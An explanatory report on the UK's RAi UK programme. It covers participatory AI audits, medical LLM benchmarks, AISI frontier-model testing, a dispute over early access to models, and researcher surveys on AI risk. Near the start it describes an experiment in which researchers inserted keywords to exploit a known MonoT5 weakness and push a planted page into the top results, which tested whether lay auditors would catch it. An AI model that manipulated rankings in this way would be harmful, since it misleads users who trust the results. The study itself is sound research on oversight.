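This shows that lay people notice things a relevance score does not measure, but experts might have noticed them too. Specialists already have separate measures of fairness in search rankings, and a shortage of women is an obvious thing to check. Rezk and colleagues did not ask experts to audit the same system. The participants' wider concerns are harder to get from a standard test, but a worry about polarisation is only a reason to investigate whether the search engine causes it.

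The researchers also planted a manipulated result in the workshops. They took the biography of a woman called Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th for the query "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, and added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. This exploited a weakness in MonoT5 already known to specialists and moved the page into the top five, the only results the participants saw. Although the participants were there to audit the system, they accepted the ranking as genuine until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely.

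Rezk and colleagues blame the trust that participants had developed in MonoT5 after its good results earlier in the session. That is plausible, but everyone had used MonoT5 before the test, so the study cannot separate trust from other causes. Participants may have been tired, since this was the last search task in a session of two and a half hours. Some may also have thought that Keaney had a real connection with the brand.

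Fringi said that participants sometimes raised issues with the health tools that the developers did not seem to have considered. This is closer to what PHAWM needs to show, but it is the researchers' own impression. A fair comparison would give experts and lay auditors the same system with planted flaws and the same amount of time, and count the flaws each group found.

Researchers outside PHAWM are working on ways to direct lay auditors' attention. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that helps users compare an AI system's outputs and discuss one another's findings. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to suggest prompts, flag possible failures and draft the report. An agent might well have flagged the odd biography, but people who trusted a search engine too readily could also trust the agent too readily and overlook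 whatever it failed to flag.

### Access and power

The Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms, objects that many user-led audits shift the work onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to investigate a system and build a case. It adds that people without good digital access, who are often among the most vulnerable, may be unable to take part. Even a lay auditor who builds a strong case cannot make the developer act on it. Participants in the search workshops felt this too, and one compared filters on the results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

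PHAWM addresses the lack of knowledge by providing definitions, examples and prompts at each step. For the problem of access, O'Hara and colleagues set out different routes through an audit for systems that are transparent, translucent or opaque. If a company reveals nothing about how its system works, auditors can still examine its outputs, but this limits what they can learn. For example, they could see that a score looks wrong for one patient but be unable to check whether it is wrong for thousands of similar patients. Where the data needed do not exist, as with income in SPARRA, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues want the audit to report the gap, and they accept that developers may have to collect more data.

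PHAWM's answer on power is less developed. The team is preparing training and support for certification, and is studying whether an audit with its method could serve as evidence that a company complies with AI regulation. If regulators or hospitals required such evidence before a purchase, a developer that failed the audit would lose the sale. Until then, an organisation can decline to hold an audit or ignore its results. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed 435 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, and found that auditing tools often fall short of making anyone accountable. The PHAWM workbench could easily have the same shortcoming unless an outside body enforces its results.

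Certification also gives companies a motive to seek an easy pass. Patrizia Di Campli San Vito called participatory auditing "a potential new selling point for AI". That gives companies a good reason to take part, but also a reason to invite people who are unlikely to object.

Participants may even limit their own demands. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a similar exercise at Geneva University Hospitals, outside the PHAWM project. Participants were less supportive of a right to human contact in the highest-stakes cases, because they doubted that a hospital could provide it. A round table on the law also influenced several of the measures they accepted. Expert advice can make proposals more realistic, but it can also persuade patients to drop a reasonable demand before the hospital has had to respond to it.

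### AdSoLve and language models

Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London leads AdSoLve. She argues that organisations are adopting LLMs without thinking about the consequences, and gives two examples: judges in the UK may use them to summarise cases, and services that answer the public's medical questions are coming. RAi UK says the project is developing benchmarks for LLMs and criteria for responsible research and innovation. It wants bias checks and explanations of a model's output to become standard procedure.

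A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. To test how well a model summarises medical notes, researchers could give it 1,000 patient records and ask doctors to list the facts that each summary must contain. A model that includes 98% of those facts but omits several allergies to common drugs is more dangerous than one that includes 95% and omits only minor details. A useful medical benchmark therefore has to give more weight to dangerous errors. It also has to show results separately for different groups of patients.

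A benchmark can score thousands of answers in the same way and be rerun whenever a supplier updates its model, which a participatory workshop could not do. But somebody has to decide which errors matter most, and patients may see consequences that engineers do not. The SPARRA participants were good at deciding which problems mattered but struggled to measure them. AdSoLve says that it also involves stakeholders, so the projects differ more in emphasis than in principle. RAi UK's annual report describes AdSoLve's aims in general terms and does not give the tasks, data or scores for any benchmark.

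### The figures from three NHS trusts

In its annual report, RAi UK says that AdSoLve piloted its toolkit in three NHS trusts. RAi UK reports that "identified demographic bias" in diagnostic AI tools fell by 15% and that clinicians' confidence in AI outputs rose by 20%. It also says the toolkit is being considered for national guidelines on how the NHS buys AI.

RAi UK does not name the trusts or the tools, define bias or confidence, or give a starting level or the number of patients or clinicians, so readers cannot assess the figures. The figures may not concern LLMs, since "diagnostic AI tools" could equally mean software that reads scans.

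An invented example shows how much the missing details matter. Suppose a diagnostic tool is tested on 200 ill patients from each of two ethnic groups. It misses 40 (20%) in group A and 20 (10%) in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. A 15% reduction would shrink the gap to 8.5 points. The tool could achieve that by missing 37 patients in group A instead of 40, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. It could also do so by missing 23 patients in group B instead of 20, which would help neither group.

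The word "identified" raises another difficulty. If it means the number of problems that staff found, a fall from 20 to 17 would count as a 15% reduction even if staff had only searched less thoroughly the second time. A good toolkit might increase identified bias at first by revealing problems that people had overlooked.

The confidence figure is even harder to interpret. Greater confidence in the tool will help patients if doctors have been overruling correct results, but it also means that fewer doctors will catch the tool's mistakes.

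Both headline numbers could improve while patients became worse off. In the example, suppose doctors at first catch half of the tool's errors in group A, so 20 of the 40 patients it misses go undiagnosed. After the pilot, the tool misses only 37, but the doctors trust it more and catch only 40% of its errors, so about 22 patients go undiagnosed. Bias in the tool has fallen by 15% and confidence has risen, but about two more patients in the disadvantaged group go undiagnosed.

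People in PHAWM's search workshops did much the same when they accepted a manipulated result from a system that had worked well for them. Teaching clinicians more about AI may not be enough to prevent this, since *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites evidence that people who understand AI still rely on it too much. A pilot could test for the problem by recording how often clinicians accept the tool's correct results and reject its wrong ones, before and after they use the toolkit.

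## Policy advice and the relationship to frontier AI safety

AdSoLve and PHAWM deal with AI tools in use. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is mainly responsible for finding out what the underlying models could do if criminals used them or people lost control of them. The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. RAi UK has no authority over AISI's testing, but its leaders have taken part in the public debate about extreme risks from AI since the programme began.

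### How AISI's work differs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the government's science department, while RAi UK is a group of academics working under a research grant. AISI tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and tries to do so before release. In April 2026 it published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulated attack on a computer network. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI has also found that recent models anyone can download hack about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

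Results like these help a government judge how soon dangerous skills will spread. They do not show whether the same model would leave an allergy out of a patient's summary, which is the kind of failure RAi UK's projects look for. The division between the two bodies' work is not strict, since AISI has also studied how chatbots persuade people. But when the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it stressed that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025), which left bias to others, including RAi UK.

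RAi UK and AISI appear to have no formal link or joint project. Both depend on the science department, which runs AISI and sponsors UKRI, and UKRI helped AISI run a separate grant scheme in 2024. But RAi UK names the science department, the Foreign Office and the Home Office as parts of government it works with, and does not mention AISI. In October 2025, members of its International Ambassadors Council proposed that RAi UK lead a network connecting research institutions with AI safety institutes, which suggests that such ties were still an ambition.

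### Ramchurn's views on extreme risk

When UKRI announced the programme in June 2023, Ramchurn said, "We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity". Two weeks earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The rest of Ramchurn's comment, in the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), was less dismissive. He wanted AI to be technically safe and researchers to understand its effects on people's wellbeing and rights. He gave no reason for ruling out a threat to humanity. A funding announcement leaves little room for an explanation, but nobody could have justified such a certain prediction.

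That November the government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where a small group of invited politicians, companies and researchers discussed frontier AI. The AI Fringe, a series of public events in the same week, let other people discuss a wider range of concerns. Some attendees later wrote a joint report, *Perspectives on the AI Fringe*, for which RAi UK collected a range of academic views.

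Ramchurn then became a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that governments commissioned at the summit. About 100 experts contributed to the edition published in January 2025, and AISI provided the secretariat. This is probably the closest RAi UK and AISI have come to working together. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the prominent researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Ramchurn concentrated on the sustainability of AI, so his role does not show that he had come to share Bengio's concern. In RAi UK's 2025 annual report, though, he wrote that the programme would focus on "greater present impacts while anticipating future threats and challenges".

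### The dispute over early access

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let AISI test the model first, although comparable American organisations had received access. The Next Web adds that Anthropic gave no public explanation and that British officials suspected it of aligning itself with the Trump administration. Anthropic had reason to seek good relations with the US government. According to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models earlier in 2026, and the company offered American officials more early access to get the controls lifted.

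RAi UK published a response on 11 September. Aled Lloyd Owen was the lead author, with contributions from Ramchurn, his deputy Gina Neff, and Wendy Hall. They argued in the title that Anthropic's refusal "heralds the end of the road for mutual collaboration on frontier AI assessment". Their worry is well founded, because AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

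For two weeks, events seemed to prove them right. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, but had since withdrawn the request. The Reuters account, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), does not give the date of the original request, so the request may or may not explain Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

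The government repeated this on 3 December, in reply to an MP who had asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. It said AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). It did not name the models or say how long AISI has to examine them, so the answer does not show that AISI tests every important release.

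"The end of the road" was therefore premature, because cooperation resumed about a month after the article appeared. But the way it resumed supports the concern behind the article. If the Telegraph is right, Britain regained access because another government changed its mind, and that government could change it again. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, though a company might respond by releasing its models there late or not at all.

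The dispute also matters for RAi UK's own subject because hospitals and police forces increasingly buy third-party tools built on frontier models. In a participatory audit, patients and doctors might discover that such a tool serves some patients badly, but they could not be expected to find out whether the underlying model can break into a network.

By the end of November, AISI had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build models without any human involvement (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could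 outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). These warnings are hard to reconcile with Ramchurn's assurance in 2023 that AI won't threaten humanity, though they don't prove that it will.

### What worries AI researchers most

RAi UK's best-known contribution to this argument comes from Public Voices in AI, one of its two satellite projects. The project aims to give the public more say in AI research and policy, especially people whom developers and officials rarely consult. University College London (UCL) also surveyed AI researchers to compare their views with the public's.

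*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opinions of more than 4,000 researchers from universities, companies and governments in over 90 countries. The UCL team expected these opinions to differ markedly from the public's, as measured by existing surveys. The two groups did differ on AI's potential benefits, but they had similar views on which risks matter most.

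One open-ended question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team analysed 3,718 of the answers. They tried automated sorting but found that reading and labelling the answers by hand captured more. Ananya Karanam did most of that work. The percentages below come from Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which RAi UK published in December 2025.

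| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Lack of explanation ("black box") | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of public participation | 0.1% |

Karanam calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction, and it does show that very few researchers think of extinction first. But the exact figure depends on how the team categorised the answers. Alignment and control (the problem of making advanced AI do what people want) has its own label, as do superintelligent AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%. The true share is lower if some answers carried several of these labels, and many answers in the survey did carry more than one label, because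 the percentages for all labels add up to about 137%. Karanam's broader finding still holds, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

AISI works on malicious use, the most common worry in the survey. A model that can attack a computer network, for example, is dangerous largely because criminals might use it. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that frontier testing is remote from most researchers' concerns.

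Karanam does not explain how the team chose whom to invite or how many people declined. Researchers who care about AI's social effects may have been more likely to answer a survey from UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation. The answers also date from summer 2025 at the latest, before AI companies reported much of the recent acceleration in their own research.

### A priority is not a probability

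Researchers in the survey picked a worry; they did not estimate how likely any disaster is. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. If 97 of them name something they already see, such as misinformation, and three name extinction, the result for extinction is 3%. It would also be 3% if all 100 put the chance at one in a million and three of them named it anyway. Karanam acknowledges that the answers' value does not lie in prediction.

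A concern can be important even if few survey respondents mention it. Only 0.1% of answers, a handful of people, mentioned a lack of public involvement in AI, which is the problem Public Voices in AI exists to address. Nobody at RAi UK would conclude from this that public involvement is unimportant. Bias, a central concern of the programme, scored only about one percentage point higher than existential risk.

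*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Respondents were told to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the figure is not an estimate of the overall chance of extinction. It is still far from negligible, though almost every respondent could still have been more worried about something else.

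O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys of this kind hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. This is a fair objection because a median of 5% can conceal one large group who answered close to zero and another who answered 20% or more. Skill at building AI also does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Some of those who rank extreme risks low may therefore never have encountered the arguments, though others may have considered and rejected them.

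The same experts can rank risks differently when the question changes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when they chose their top three concerns, but 20th when specialists rated severity. The answer format also matters. When choosing from a list, 21.6% picked "dangerous capabilities" as a top concern, but people writing their own answers might seldom have thought of that phrase.

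### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

O'Donovan and colleagues argue from their results that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Ministers have limited time and money, so a focus on extinction may leave less of both for present harms, such as incorrect medical risk scores and mistaken identifications by facial recognition. Talk of speculative risks can also benefit AI companies by drawing attention away from the products they sell today.

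The British record offers some support for the claim that frontier safety crowds out work on present harms, since AISI does not focus on bias. But the government funded RAi UK in the same months as the taskforce that became AISI. A survey of researchers' worries cannot show crowding out, which would require evidence that work on present harms lost money or attention because frontier safety gained it.

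People who give priority to extreme risks reply that a danger nobody has experienced is rarely the first that comes to mind. Few homeowners would name fire as their main worry about their house, but most insure against it because the loss would be so large. Governments may also need to prepare early because they could not learn from an extinction. The 3% figure therefore cannot settle the matter. But this argument doesn't show how likely such a disaster is, and it would justify very little spending if the probability were tiny.

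Many AI researchers seem to hold both views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that more than half of those asked thought people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% of respondents to a separate question wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. The survey's definition of this research included policy work on AI's public benefits, so not all of the 70% had extinction in mind.

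### Advice on other subjects

Three-quarters of RAi UK's policy work in 2024–25 dealt with national policy. Besides its evidence on human rights, the programme responded to two government consultations and one from the United Nations. The effect of these responses is hard to determine.

The consultation on copyright was about how far AI companies may train their models on other people's work. Thirteen researchers, including Ramchurn, Neff and PROBabLE Futures' leader Marion Oswald, wrote RAi UK's response. Four wrote the response on AI Management Essentials, a tool that the science department designed to help companies, especially small ones, assess how they manage AI. In its annual report, RAi UK gives each response's subject and authors but not its recommendations, and does not claim that either response changed a decision. The copyright consultation drew more than 11,000 responses, so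 even a change that RAi UK had asked for would be hard to trace to its advice.

The third response was to *Governing AI for Humanity*, the interim report of a UN advisory body. RAi UK's summary mentions a call for "closer alignment between international norms and how AI is developed and rolled out". The UN used almost the same words to describe its own interim report, so the call probably came from the UN rather than RAi UK. The UN published a final version in September 2024, but RAi UK does not identify any part of that version that its researchers influenced.

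RAi UK states its own position more clearly in a July 2025 paper on low- and middle-income countries. The paper, co-written by partners in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America, argues that these countries should not simply copy AI rules from richer ones. Such rules can overlook local needs, and the concentration of AI development in a few places already makes inequality worse. The paper calls for international policy that includes poorer countries, but this aim is so broad that no single decision could show that anyone had adopted it.

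The International Ambassadors Council is meant to share this kind of advice abroad. At its first meetings, chaired by Hall and Sana Khareghani, members favoured practical guides and national rules that are compatible but not identical. They also wanted joint testing of AI and "apolitical" niches in which the council could make a visible difference. Joint testing of frontier models may not be apolitical, since a government can block a test by asking its companies to withhold a model.
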